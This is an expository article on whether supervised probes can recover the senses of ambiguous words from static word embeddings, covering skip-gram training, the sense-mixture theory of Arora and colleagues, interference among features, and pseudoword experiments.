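# Testing which word senses static word embeddings encode with supervised classifiers

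## Word vectors, ambiguous words and probes

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of usually 50 to 400 numbers. Programs learn these vectors from large bodies of text, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. A static embedding gives each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in. "Apple" therefore has the same vector in a recipe as in a report on smartphone sales, although it means a fruit in one and a company in the other. Since about 2015, researchers have tested what such vectors contain by training classifiers on them. Using words whose meanings they know, they train a classifier to recognise one meaning from the vectors alone, then check whether it also recognises that meaning in words left out of the training.

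### How a program learns vectors from neighbouring words

Static embeddings are based on the idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, which goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris in the 1950s. "Engine" and "motor" appear beside many of the same words, so a program that records each word's neighbours will produce similar records for the two without using a dictionary.

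Skip-gram, which a group at Google published in 2013, turns this into a prediction task. Every word in the vocabulary starts with two random vectors, an input vector and an output vector. The program moves through the text one word at a time and adjusts the vectors so that the current word's input vector better predicts the words around it. In the version that *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced, the program picks the window's width at random for each position, up to a set maximum. With a maximum of five, the adjacent word is always included, and the word five places away is included one time in five on average.

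The basic model gives the probability of finding word $c$ near word $w$ as

$$p(c \mid w)=\frac{\exp(v'_c\cdot v_w)}{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\exp(v'_j\cdot v_w)}$$

where $v_w$ is the input vector of $w$, $v'_c$ is the output vector of $c$, and $W$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. The dot is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The sum under the line runs over the whole vocabulary, which can mean millions of words, so computing it at every step costs too much. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with a cheaper task, negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours the program draws $k$ random words $n_1,\dots,n_k$ as decoys (two to five are enough with a large corpus) and tries to increase

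$$\log\sigma(v'_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-v'_{n_i}\cdot v_w)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Taking the slope of this expression shows what a single pair of neighbours does to the input vector, with $\eta$ for the step size:

$$v_w \leftarrow v_w+\eta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(v'_c\cdot v_w)\big)\,v'_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(v'_{n_i}\cdot v_w)\,v'_{n_i}\Big]$$

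The vector of $w$ moves towards the output vector of its real neighbour and away from those of the decoys, and it moves further when the prediction is worse. Words with similar neighbours get similar updates, so their vectors move closer together. The program also skips most occurrences of very common words, since nearly every word occurs near "the". At the typical setting that Mikolov and colleagues give, it skips about 97 percent of the occurrences of a word that makes up one percent of the text. After training, the input vectors become the embedding.

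Several other methods also produce tables of word vectors. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits vectors directly to counts of how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. fastText, introduced in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016), represents a word as the sum of vectors for its character sequences ("whe", "her" and "ere" in "where"), so even a word absent from the training text gets a vector. Count-based PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information) vectors are computed without prediction. Each coordinate corresponds to one context word $c$ and holds $\log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)}$, which measures how much more often $w$ and $c$ occur together than chance would predict, with negative values replaced by zero. Structured skip-gram keeps separate output vectors for each context position, so it distinguishes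 a word to the left of $w$ from the same word to its right.

### One vector for several senses

None of these procedures checks which meaning a word has in a given sentence. Every occurrence of "apple" updates the same row of the table. If nine in ten occurrences refer to the company, about nine in ten updates come from words that appear near the company's name, and the rest come from words that appear near the fruit's. The result is a conflated vector, a single vector that represents all the senses of an ambiguous word. A sense's dominance is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense.

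In *From Word to Sense Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2018) call the use of one vector for all of a word's senses the "meaning conflation deficiency" and describe a side effect on other words. "Rat" is similar to "mouse" the animal, and "screen" is similar to "mouse" the device. Training therefore pulls both words towards the single vector for "mouse". This also pulls them towards each other, though they have little in common, because under ordinary distance two points close to a third cannot be far apart.

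Linguists distinguish polysemy, where a word's senses are related, from homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form. "Lamb" is polysemous because the meat comes from the animal, and so is "mouse" because the device was named after the rodent. The "bat" that flies and the "bat" that hits a ball are homonyms. "Apple" fits neither label neatly, because the company took its name from the fruit but shares hardly any of its contexts. Embedding methods learn only from contexts, so the relatedness of two senses can affect the vector only as far as related senses appear in more similar contexts than unrelated ones. This is plausible for "lamb" and much less so for "apple".

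The number of senses a word has also depends on the lexicographers who compile a dictionary or a database such as WordNet. They identify senses by grouping examples of use, and others might group the same examples differently. WordNet, which covers English, lists only one sense for about 83 percent of its roughly 155,000 words. Frequent words tend to have more senses, however, so ambiguity is more common in running text than that figure suggests. Many probing studies avoid fine dictionary distinctions by using broad semantic classes, such as food, person or organization, in place of senses. "Lamb" then has the senses food and living thing.

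Some researchers avoid conflating a word's senses by training a separate vector for each one. Others have moved to contextual models, which now dominate language processing and compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that static embeddings remain in use where models must be small and fast, and that they still give the verb "run" and the noun "run" the same vector. Social scientists and psychologists also use static embeddings as measuring instruments, for example to trace how gender and ethnic stereotypes changed over time. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) defends this practice because researchers can work with simple directions in the embedding space and inspect the words nearest to any point, but it counts the conflation of senses as the core limitation of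 static embeddings. For researchers who measure a word's meaning this way, it matters which of its senses the vector encodes.

### What a probe is

A probe is a supervised classifier that predicts a label from a word's vector alone, to test what the vector contains. The researcher collects words with known labels, such as food or not food, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. Its score shows how well the label can be recovered from vectors it did not train on. The input must be only the vector, because a system that also read the sentence could work out the sense of "apple" from the surrounding words, and its success would be weak evidence of what the vector contains.

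Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which were perhaps the earliest. Until then, most evaluations had either compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings or put the vectors into a larger system and checked whether it improved. Neither approach showed what kind of information the vectors held. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on single word vectors in seven languages to predict grammatical properties such as part of speech, gender and tense. With skip-gram vectors, the classifier got the part of speech right 94.4 percent of the time. Earlier work had grouped similar vectors into 1,000 clusters without supervision and labelled each cluster, which gave an accuracy of 81.1 or 85.8 percent depending on the window. Köhn suggested that the clustering had lost information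 that the vectors contained.

Köhn also had to account for ambiguous words. "Put", for example, can be present or past tense, but a classifier that sees only its vector must give the same answer every time. Köhn therefore estimated a ceiling on accuracy by assigning each word its most common label in the training data, and the better embeddings came close to it. This design treats the less common label as unavoidable error, whereas research on word senses tests whether the vector encodes that label too.

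The sense studies mainly use four kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both learn a weight for each coordinate, add up the weighted coordinates and compare the total with a threshold. This gives a flat boundary with the class on one side. Logistic regression places the boundary by fitting probabilities to the labels, while an SVM places it to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. A small neural network, often called a multi-layer perceptron, passes the vector through a layer of non-linear units, so its boundary can curve. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the labels of the training words whose vectors are most similar to the new one, without learning a boundary.

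The studies report their results in four measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.
- Precision is the share of the words a probe assigns to a class that really belong to it.
- Recall is the share of the words in a class that the probe finds.
- F1 combines precision and recall as $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either of them is low.

Accuracy can overstate a probe's performance when a class is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test words are foods and that a probe labels 25 words as foods, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 about 0.67. Its accuracy is 98.5 percent, but a probe that never labeled any word as a food would have an accuracy of 98 percent.

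### Why nearest neighbours are not enough

The simplest way to see what a vector means is to list the words closest to it. Closeness usually means full-vector similarity, the cosine of the angle between two whole vectors. Every coordinate affects this cosine, so whatever takes up most of the vector determines the result. In a conflated vector, that is normally the dominant sense.

*Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates probing with a two-dimensional diagram in which each word is a point and each semantic class has its own boundary line. "Google" falls on the positive side of the organization line only, while "Apple" falls on the positive side of both the organization and food lines. In an invented example, the horizontal axis stands for food contexts and the vertical axis for company contexts, with "google" at (0.2, 4), "banana" at (4, 0.1) and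 "apple" at (1.5, 3.8). The cosine between "apple" and "google" is 0.95, and between "apple" and "banana" only 0.39, so a list of neighbours would show "apple" only as a company. But a food boundary at 1 on the horizontal axis puts "apple" on the same side as "banana", and an organization boundary at 1 on the vertical axis puts it with "google". Although the food sense takes up little of the vector, the food probe can detect it because it uses only the direction that matters for food.

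Real embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions, and the boundaries between classes need not line up with the axes. The extra dimensions allow linear boundaries to separate more combinations of classes. A word may or may not belong to each of three classes, which gives eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region. Three planes in three-dimensional space can create all eight.

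Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016), in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*, compared a supervised classifier with nearest-neighbour lookup on an artificial language of nouns and adjectives, each masculine or feminine. Gender was easy to learn from the surrounding words but accounted for only a small part of the differences between words. A linear SVM trained on the nouns classified the gender of every adjective correctly for all six embedding methods they tried. Each word's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, however, had the wrong gender 29 percent of the time with PPMI vectors and 25 percent with a learned embedding. The SVM had an advantage because it was trained on gender labels, which cosine similarity doesn't use. But a probe is meant to use such labels, and the perfect score shows that the vectors encoded gender.

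They found a similar gap in real web text, where they predicted which of 102 types, such as politician or author, applied to people, places and other entities. A small neural network scored between 61.6 and 66.2 depending on the embedding, while copying the types of the nearest entity scored between 44.0 and 57.1. The gap narrowed for entities that occurred more than 100 times, and with skip-gram vectors copying scored slightly higher than the network, 71.5 to 69.9. The ranking of the embeddings also depended on the test. Skip-gram scored highest with nearest neighbours, and structured skip-gram scored highest with the neural network. These results are evidence about several properties in one vector and only indirectly about ambiguous words, because a politician who also writes books is still one person.

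### The two questions

Researchers can train a probe to predict from a word's vector whether the word has a particular sense. They use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each semantic class, so a word can belong to several classes at once. For example, the food probe and the living-thing probe should both classify "lamb" as positive. Researchers can also train a single classifier to separate the vectors of ambiguous words from those of unambiguous ones, whatever their senses are. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues ran both tests on the same vectors, using Wikipedia links to label the senses. The results of the two tests can differ, because a vector might carry some general mark of ambiguity but too little information about a rare sense for any probe to identify it.

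## Theory: how several senses can share one vector

How well a probe can find a rare sense depends on how training mixes a word's senses into its conflated vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2018) derives the mixture from a simple model of how text is generated. Under that model, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately an average of its sense vectors, weighted in proportion to how often each sense occurs. A sense vector is the vector that training would produce from the word's occurrences in one sense alone. Every sense therefore contributes to the conflated vector, but a rare sense contributes little.

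### The discourse model and its two theorems

In the model, every stretch of text has a topic. Arora and colleagues call it a discourse and represent it as a vector $c$ in the same space as the word vectors. The topic drifts slowly as the text goes on. While it is $c$, the word $w$ appears with probability

$$p(w\mid c)=\frac{\exp(v_w\cdot c)}{Z_c},\qquad Z_c=\sum_{w'}\exp(v_{w'}\cdot c)$$

so words whose vectors point the same way as $c$ appear often. On Wikipedia text, most of the probability for a given topic falls on about 100 words.

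The first theorem needs three more assumptions. The topic stays the same within a window of $n$ words, and the words in the window are drawn independently, so their order does not matter. Topics follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around zero with covariance matrix $S$. The quantity $Z_c$ depends only on the length of $c$, with $Z_c\approx Z\exp(\lVert c\rVert^2)$ for a constant $Z$, which is plausible if word vectors are spread evenly in all directions.

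Now take every window that contains $w$, average the vectors of the words in it, and average the results over all the windows. Call this average context $u_w$. Theorem 1 states that

$$v_w\approx A\,u_w$$

where $A$ is a matrix that is the same for every word. The proof compares two estimates of the topic. Someone who knows only that $w$ occurred would use Bayes' rule and estimate the topic as $(S^{-1}+2I)^{-1}v_w$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Someone who knows all $n$ words in the window would estimate it as $(S^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}\sum_i v_{w_i}$. The average of the better-informed estimate over all windows containing $w$ must equal the less-informed one, so

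$$(S^{-1}+2I)^{-1}v_w\approx n\,(S^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}u_w$$

Solving for $v_w$ gives $A=n(S^{-1}+2I)(S^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}$. Only $S$ and $n$ appear in $A$, which is why it doesn't change from word to word.

Theorem 2 follows quickly. Suppose "apple" occurs 900 times as the company and 100 times as the fruit. Its average context is 0.9 times the average context of the company sense plus 0.1 times that of the food sense. Multiplying by $A$ preserves these proportions, so the vector of "apple" is roughly 0.9 times the company vector plus 0.1 times the food vector. For a word whose senses occur $f_1, f_2,\dots$ times and have sense vectors $v_{w,1}, v_{w,2},\dots$,

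$$v_w\approx\sum_i \frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\,v_{w,i}$$

This is the weighted sum of the sense vectors; a uniform sum would give every sense the same weight. The sense vectors need not be at right angles, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) points out with the example of "bank".

The probability of an ambiguous word such as "apple" has one peak when the topic is food and another when it is business, but no single vector in the model's formula for $p(w\mid c)$ can produce two separate peaks. Theorem 2 gets the average topic right but loses the peaks. Real embedding methods also fit the model only approximately, and structured skip-gram uses word order, which the model ignores. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) also lists ambiguous words such as "bank" among the limitations of its model.

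### An earlier derivation gave rare senses more weight

The paper's July 2016 preprint, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), derives a different formula for the weights from pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm used in the PPMI vectors before negative values are set to zero. In this version, training chooses vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to the words' PMI. The preprint then derives the vector that results from merging two unrelated words into one. It assumes that the original vectors fit their PMI values perfectly, that no neighbour occurs with both words, and that the vectors of each word's neighbours scatter evenly around that word's own vector.

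Suppose "pie" has a PMI of 5 with the food sense of "apple", and that this sense makes up a tenth of the word's occurrences. "Pie" appears beside "apple" as often as it appears beside the food sense, but "apple" as a whole is ten times as frequent. This divides the ratio inside the logarithm by ten, so the PMI falls by $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, to 2.7. If all the fruit's neighbours behave like "pie", the food vector has a weight of about 0.54. For the company sense, the PMI falls by only $\ln(10/9)\approx 0.1$, and the weight is about 0.98. Under Theorem 2 the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9.

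In general, if the common sense is $r$ times as frequent as the rare one, the preprint's result is

$$v_w\approx\big(1-c_1\ln(1+1/r)\big)\,v_{\text{common}}+\big(1-c_2\ln(1+r)\big)\,v_{\text{rare}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. When Arora and colleagues fitted weights to artificially merged words, the common word's weight was about 1 and the rare word's about $1-0.5\log_{10}r$.

The two formulas differ because the 2018 proof averages contexts, whereas the 2016 derivation matches logarithms, which shrink much more slowly than the frequencies themselves. According to the preprint, the logarithm makes rare senses detectable, but Theorem 2 has no logarithm. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues could measure which version is closer to real embeddings because they trained sense vectors on labelled Wikipedia text.

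### When a linear probe misses a sense

In the calculations below, an intercept added to a linear probe's total takes the place of the threshold, so the probe answers "yes" when the result is above zero. If the word's vector is a weighted sum, its score is the same weighted sum of the scores of its senses. In the following invented example, a food probe gives the food sense vector +1 and the company sense vector −1 before adding the intercept, which is 0.4. A word with food share $a$ then scores

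$$a\cdot(+1)+(1-a)\cdot(-1)+0.4=2a-0.6$$

The probe detects the food sense only if $a$ is above 0.3. A word split equally between the senses scores 0.4, so the probe detects its food sense. At a food share of 0.1 the score is −0.4, and the probe misses the sense. The food component is still in the vector, but the company component outweighs it.

With the weights that Arora and colleagues fitted in 2016, the same probe would find rarer senses:

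| Food share | Score with weights from Theorem 2 | Score with the 2016 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.08 |

Under the 2016 weights, the cut-off falls from a share of 0.3 to about 0.14. With either cut-off, the theory predicts that a probe's recall on held-out words will depend heavily on how dominant the sense is, and will be poor for senses below some share.

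The cut-off also depends on the other sense. Suppose the word's second meaning is an animal, and that animals score −0.5 on the food probe because their contexts are more similar to those of food. The score becomes $1.5a-0.1$, and the probe detects the food sense at any share above about 0.07. The probe can therefore classify two words differently even if their food senses are equally rare. Researchers can check this by grouping ambiguous words by their pairs of classes.

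### A yes-or-no label on a gradual mixture

Raising the intercept would catch rarer senses, but it would also accept more words that lack the sense, because real words in a class do not all have the same score. If the vectors were perfectly clean, an intercept just below 1 would accept every word with even a small food share and reject every pure company name. Suppose instead that the scores of pure company names vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the intercept at 0.4, a company name has to be three standard deviations above average to pass as a food, which happens about once in 740 cases. With the intercept at 0.8, one standard deviation is enough, and about 16 percent pass. If there are 1,000 company names and only 20 words with a food share between 0.1 and 0.3, the higher intercept gains at most 20 correct answers and adds about 160 wrong ones, so training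 will normally leave the boundary where those 20 words fail.

This difficulty arises because the label "has a food sense" changes from no to yes as soon as the food share exceeds zero, while the vector moves gradually from the company cluster to the food cluster as that share grows. Ambiguous words lie on the line between the clusters, and a flat boundary has to cross that line somewhere. In the same example, a matching company probe would accept words with a company share above 0.3. Both probes would then accept only words with food shares between 0.3 and 0.7, and ambiguous words outside that range would appear to have only one sense.

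The choice of training words also moves the boundary. If the probe is trained only on unambiguous words and the two clusters are equally spread, the boundary falls midway between them, at a share of 0.5, and the theory implies that the probe will miss every minority sense. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze used such a training set for their artificial ambiguous words, which makes their test demanding. Adding words in which the sense has only a small share, labelled as positive, pulls the boundary towards the cluster of words without the sense. A non-linear probe can correctly classify some words that a linear probe misses, but it cannot separate a rare sense from ordinary variation between words when both affect the vector by the same amount.

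### Interference among many senses

The example used only one direction, but an embedding has to keep thousands of senses apart in a few hundred dimensions. In 300 dimensions, at most 300 directions can be at right angles to one another. Any further ones must overlap, so a probe for one sense also responds slightly to others. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this interference. If a vector is a sum of components $z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the direction of sense $j$ and $z_j$ its strength, a linear probe with weight vector $b_i$ for sense $i$ reads

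$$\hat z_i=\sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j)$$

Every term with $j\neq i$ is interference. It can raise the probe's output so that the probe detects a sense the word lacks, or lower it so that the probe misses a sense the word has.

A rough calculation suggests that a sense with a small share of a word's vector can be hard to detect. Suppose 2,000 sense directions are placed at random in 300 dimensions. The cosine between any two typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{300}\approx 0.058$. Let "apple" be 0.9 times its company direction plus 0.1 times its food direction, and let each sense's score be the dot product of this vector with the sense's direction. The food sense scores about 0.1. The scores of senses that "apple" lacks vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.052, nearly all of it due to the company component. About 56 of the 1,998 absent senses will score above 0.1 by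 chance, so the scores don't distinguish the food sense from them. At a food share of 0.3, practically no absent sense will score as high as the food sense.

A trained probe can do better than this because it need not use the sense's own direction. Garg and colleagues show that a probe vector only has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* senses' directions, so training can tilt it away from the senses that interfere most. But if a linear probe has to work for every combination of up to $k$ active features out of $m$, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as $k^2$. They prove that the same limit holds for yes-or-no classifiers. Nonlinear decoding methods need only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. When 100 of a million concepts are active at once, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that nonlinear decoding needs roughly 920 dimensions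 and linear probes need 20,000.

Words have far fewer senses than that, which makes the gap smaller. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the limit concerns how many features are active together rather than how many exist. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, also shows that the requirement drops if the probe has to work only for a typical combination rather than for all of them. With randomly placed directions and no other noise,

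$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

dimensions are enough to keep every reading within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability $1-\delta$. For 2,000 senses, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of failure, this gives 181 dimensions for a word with two senses and 452 for a word with five. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination needs about 3,600 for five. An embedding of 300 dimensions therefore has room for two senses at full strength but may not for five, and a sense with a weight of 0.1 needs a much finer tolerance than 0.5. The formula is a guarantee, so fewer dimensions can also work.

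Interference should be weaker for broad semantic classes than for fine senses. A few dozen classes could fit in 300 dimensions without overlap, although the vector must also hold grammar, style and everything else that affects a word's neighbours. If interference matters in practice, probes should do better with larger embeddings and worse on words with many senses.

### Reading the senses out by sparse coding

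Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal what its parts are. The vector of "tie" can be split into a clothing part, a sports part and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring all words to share one stock of parts. Their method, sparse coding, looks for a set of directions $A_1,\dots,A_m$ such that every word vector is close to a combination of only a few of them:

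$$v_w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j+\eta_w,\qquad\text{at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ non-zero}$$

where $\eta_w$ is an error term. The program alternates between choosing the best few directions for each word and adjusting the directions to reduce the total error. For about 60,000 words in 300 dimensions, the best settings were about 2,000 directions and at most five per word. Because the directions are so much fewer than the words, each one has to serve many words, so the clothing part of "tie" comes from the same direction that helps to describe "blouse".

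Arora and colleagues call these directions discourse atoms and interpret each one by listing the words nearest to it. Of the five atoms for "tie", one is near "trousers" and "waistcoat", another is near "season" and "championship", a third is near "goalless" and "equaliser", and a fourth is near "wires" and "cables". The last is near words about opera singers, which is a mistake. The method often makes mistakes in the last atom or two. About 100 of the 2,000 atoms were meaningless, and the researchers discarded them.

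To test the atoms, they took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses and described each sense by eight related words. For each ambiguous word, the program was given 20 candidate senses, some true and some borrowed from other words, and had to pick out the true ones. When it picked four, 63 percent of its choices were right and it found 70 percent of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. The scoring formula also uses the similarity between the candidate senses and the word's own vector, which weakens the result as evidence for the atoms. *Geometry of Polysemy* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) later reported about equally good results on this test using ordinary word2vec vectors and no atoms.

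Researchers could test sparse coding more directly by training one food probe on the raw vectors and another on each word's list of atom weights, using the same training and held-out words. If interference hides the food sense of "apple", the probe on atom weights should find it more often, because sparse coding fits the company and food parts together instead of measuring each one separately. If the food part is too weak, it will not be among the five atoms and both probes will miss it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a related comparison on the internal vectors of language models. In artificial data, sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true directions, even in combinations absent from training. Learning the directions was the hard part, since the learned ones often pointed the wrong way. A poor result from a probe on atom weights might therefore reflect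 bad atoms rather than missing senses.

### Contexts that meet in a line

Mu and colleagues describe a word's ambiguity using the sentences around it rather than a sum. They took the roughly 21 content words near an occurrence of a word and measured how much of the variation among their vectors a few directions could capture. Three directions out of 300 captured at least 45 percent, and four captured at least half in almost every case. For 21 random words, four directions would capture about 20 percent. The vectors in each context therefore lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, a flat slice through the embedding space.

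For a word with one sense, these slices all pass near a common line, and the word's vector lies close to it. "Typhoon" occurs in 14,829 Wikipedia contexts. The average cosine between its vector and the context slices, computed without "typhoon" itself, was 0.69, against 0.31 for random contexts. An ambiguous word has one line per sense. The slices for contexts in which "crane" is a machine pass near one line, and those for contexts in which it is a bird pass near another. Mu and colleagues find the lines with a form of clustering. They start with random lines, assign each context to the nearest one, recompute each line from its contexts, and repeat.

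Mu and colleagues claim only for words with one sense that the word vector lies where the sense subspaces meet, though their account is sometimes shortened to say this of all words. They do not place the single vector of "crane" on either line, and they use the linear sum to explain why ordinary vectors still capture frequent senses. For this they assume that a frequent sense has a weight close to 1, which two senses can both have under the 2016 formula but not under Theorem 2. They also doubt how generally the sum holds, because they found it "fragile" when they merged many words at once. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (2020) instead describes an ambiguous word as a point where separate regions of meaning are glued together, four of them for "mole".

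The subspace account implies that a sense's line depends on what its contexts have in common, not on its share of the word's occurrences, provided there are enough contexts to locate the line. A food probe that takes the line of one sense as input should therefore recognise a rare food sense that a probe on the conflated vector misses. This would show that the text contained the information and that compression into one vector weakened it. The probe would have to be trained as well as tested on lines, because lines occupy a narrow part of the space. Two random lines have an average cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.13 for two random word vectors.

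## Experiments with artificial ambiguity

According to the theory, a probe's success depends on the share of a word's occurrences that carry the sense. Measuring this share in ordinary text requires labelling the occurrences by hand, and little text has such labels. *A Large-Scale Pseudoword-Based Evaluation Framework* (Pilehvar and Navigli, 2014) describes SemCor as the largest annotation effort up to then. SemCor has about 235,000 labels, which cover roughly 15 percent of the words in WordNet, with ten occurrences per word on average. Researchers who create the ambiguous words themselves know every sense and its exact frequency without hand labelling.

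### How to build an ambiguous word

The older method is to replace two different words in a corpus with one token, a pseudoword. *Paving the Way to a Large-scale Pseudosense-annotated Dataset* (Pilehvar and Navigli, 2013) merges "airplane" and "river", so that the Wright brothers invent the airplane-river and the Nile is the longest airplane-river in the world. The researcher records the original word at each position as the sense label. Gale, Church and Yarowsky, and independently Schütze, proposed the method in 1992 to evaluate programs for word sense disambiguation, which choose the right sense of a word in a given sentence. *One Sense Per Collocation* (Yarowsky, 1993) uses the example of "guerrilla" and "reptile" and argues that the supply of pseudowords is nearly unlimited and the correct answers are fully reliable. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* adds that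 the experimenter can choose two words of the same frequency or part of speech. Each word should have only one sense, or the pseudoword will contain unrecorded ambiguity.

In an embedding experiment, the researcher trains vectors on the altered corpus and examines the single vector for "airplane-river". The vectors for "airplane" and "river" from the original corpus serve as its sense vectors.

The other method is to generate an entire language from rules. The researcher then controls every context and frequency, but the language has little in common with a real one. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze used this method in tests published in 2016.

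### A language with five ambiguous words

The test of ambiguity uses an artificial grammar to generate 100,000 three-word sentences, and the middle word is the one under study. It appears either between an *a* word and a *b* word or between a *c* word and a *d* word, with ten words of each of these four types. The two contexts represent two meanings. Fifty middle words occur only in *a–b* contexts, 45 occur only in *c–d* contexts, and five ambiguous words occur in both. The grammar's probabilities give every middle word about 1,000 occurrences, so a classifier cannot recognise the ambiguous words by their frequency.

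The probe has to find the *c–d* sense. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze set its share of an ambiguous word's occurrences to $\beta=2^{-\alpha}$ and raised $\alpha$ from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. Some of the eleven settings are:

| $\alpha$ | Share of the tested sense | How many times as frequent the other sense is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 43.5% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 37.9% | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.8 |
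| 1.7 | 30.8% | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 25.0% | 3.0 |

They compared six embedding methods: PPMI, skip-gram, structured skip-gram, CBOW (continuous bag of words), LBL (a log-bilinear model) and CWindow (continuous window). The last three predict a word from its neighbours, the reverse of skip-gram, and differ in how they combine the neighbours' vectors. CBOW adds them, LBL adds them with weights that depend on position, and CWindow places them end to end, so the left neighbour stays separate from the right one. For each method, they trained a linear SVM on the unambiguous words, labelled by whether the word can occur in a *c–d* context, and tested it on the five ambiguous words. They ran 50 trials at each setting, so each accuracy figure is based on 250 classifications.

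When the two senses were equally frequent, the SVMs were close to 100 percent correct with all six methods. With PPMI vectors, accuracy fell steeply between $\alpha=1.4$ and $\alpha=1.5$, and every answer was wrong from 1.5 onwards, where the tested sense made up about 35 percent of occurrences or less. The other five methods were more robust. From least to most robust, they were CBOW, LBL, structured skip-gram, skip-gram and CWindow. With skip-gram and CWindow vectors, accuracy was still close to 100 percent at $\alpha=2.0$, where the other sense is three times as frequent.

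The abrupt failure of PPMI is consistent with a classifier that has a flat boundary and word vectors that shift gradually as the mixture of senses changes. The five words have the same share of each sense and the same kinds of neighbours, so their vectors reach the boundary at almost the same point. In real text, shares and neighbours vary from word to word, so the vectors would cross the boundary at different points and accuracy would decline more slowly.

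The success of skip-gram and CWindow is harder to explain. A boundary midway between the two clusters of unambiguous words should miss any sense with a share below one half. If the *c–d* sense scores +1 and the *a–b* sense −1, a word whose *c–d* sense has a 25 percent share scores −0.5 with the proportional weights of Theorem 2. With the logarithmic weights that Arora and colleagues fitted in 2016, it scores −0.24. The SVMs nevertheless detected the *c–d* sense in these words, so either their boundaries were closer to the *a–b* cluster or the vectors were not simple mixtures of the two senses.

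The test does not rule out the first explanation. All five test words can occur in *c–d* contexts, so the right answer was always yes, and a probe biased towards yes would have scored just as well. With such a bias, a probe for the *a–b* sense could fail. Each of the 95 unambiguous middle words is either an *a–b* word or a *c–d* word, so if an SVM learned from these words alone, reversing the labels would produce the same boundary with opposite answers. The *a–b* probe would then reject the five ambiguous words, although three quarters of their occurrences are in *a–b* contexts. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze assigned all the remaining words to the training set, which may include the 40 context words. If it does, these are negative examples for both senses, and the two probes need not mirror each other exactly. Testing both senses of the same five words would have shown whether the probes had such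 a bias. The result does show that a quarter of a word's occurrences can be enough to distinguish its vector from those of pure *a–b* words.

Real words are usually more skewed than this. Nakov and Hearst, in *Category-Based Pseudowords*, cite a 1999 finding that the more frequent sense of a two-sense word accounts for 92 percent of its occurrences on average. The other sense's 8 percent share corresponds to $\alpha\approx 3.6$, far beyond the last setting that Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze tried. They concluded that a single vector can represent several senses but that skewed frequencies remain the main challenge.

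### Rare words and shared neighbours

Two more tests in the same study help to explain why a rare sense is difficult. In one, Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze added 20 new middle words that occurred once each, ten in an *a–b* context and ten in a *c–d* context. The SVM trained on PPMI vectors labelled all 20 as *a–b* words, which is no better than chance. With each of the five learned embeddings, the SVM classified all 20 correctly. A PPMI vector for such a word has only two non-zero entries, one for each neighbour. The learned methods learn from the rest of the text that the ten *c* words are alike, so one occurrence beside any of them is as informative as many.

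One occurrence was thus enough to identify a *c–d* word, but 250 occurrences in *c–d* contexts were not always enough to identify a *c–d* sense. The vector of a word that occurs once reflects only that occurrence, whereas the ambiguous word also has 750 occurrences in *a–b* contexts, which pull its vector the other way. At least in this language, competition from the other sense matters more than a lack of examples.

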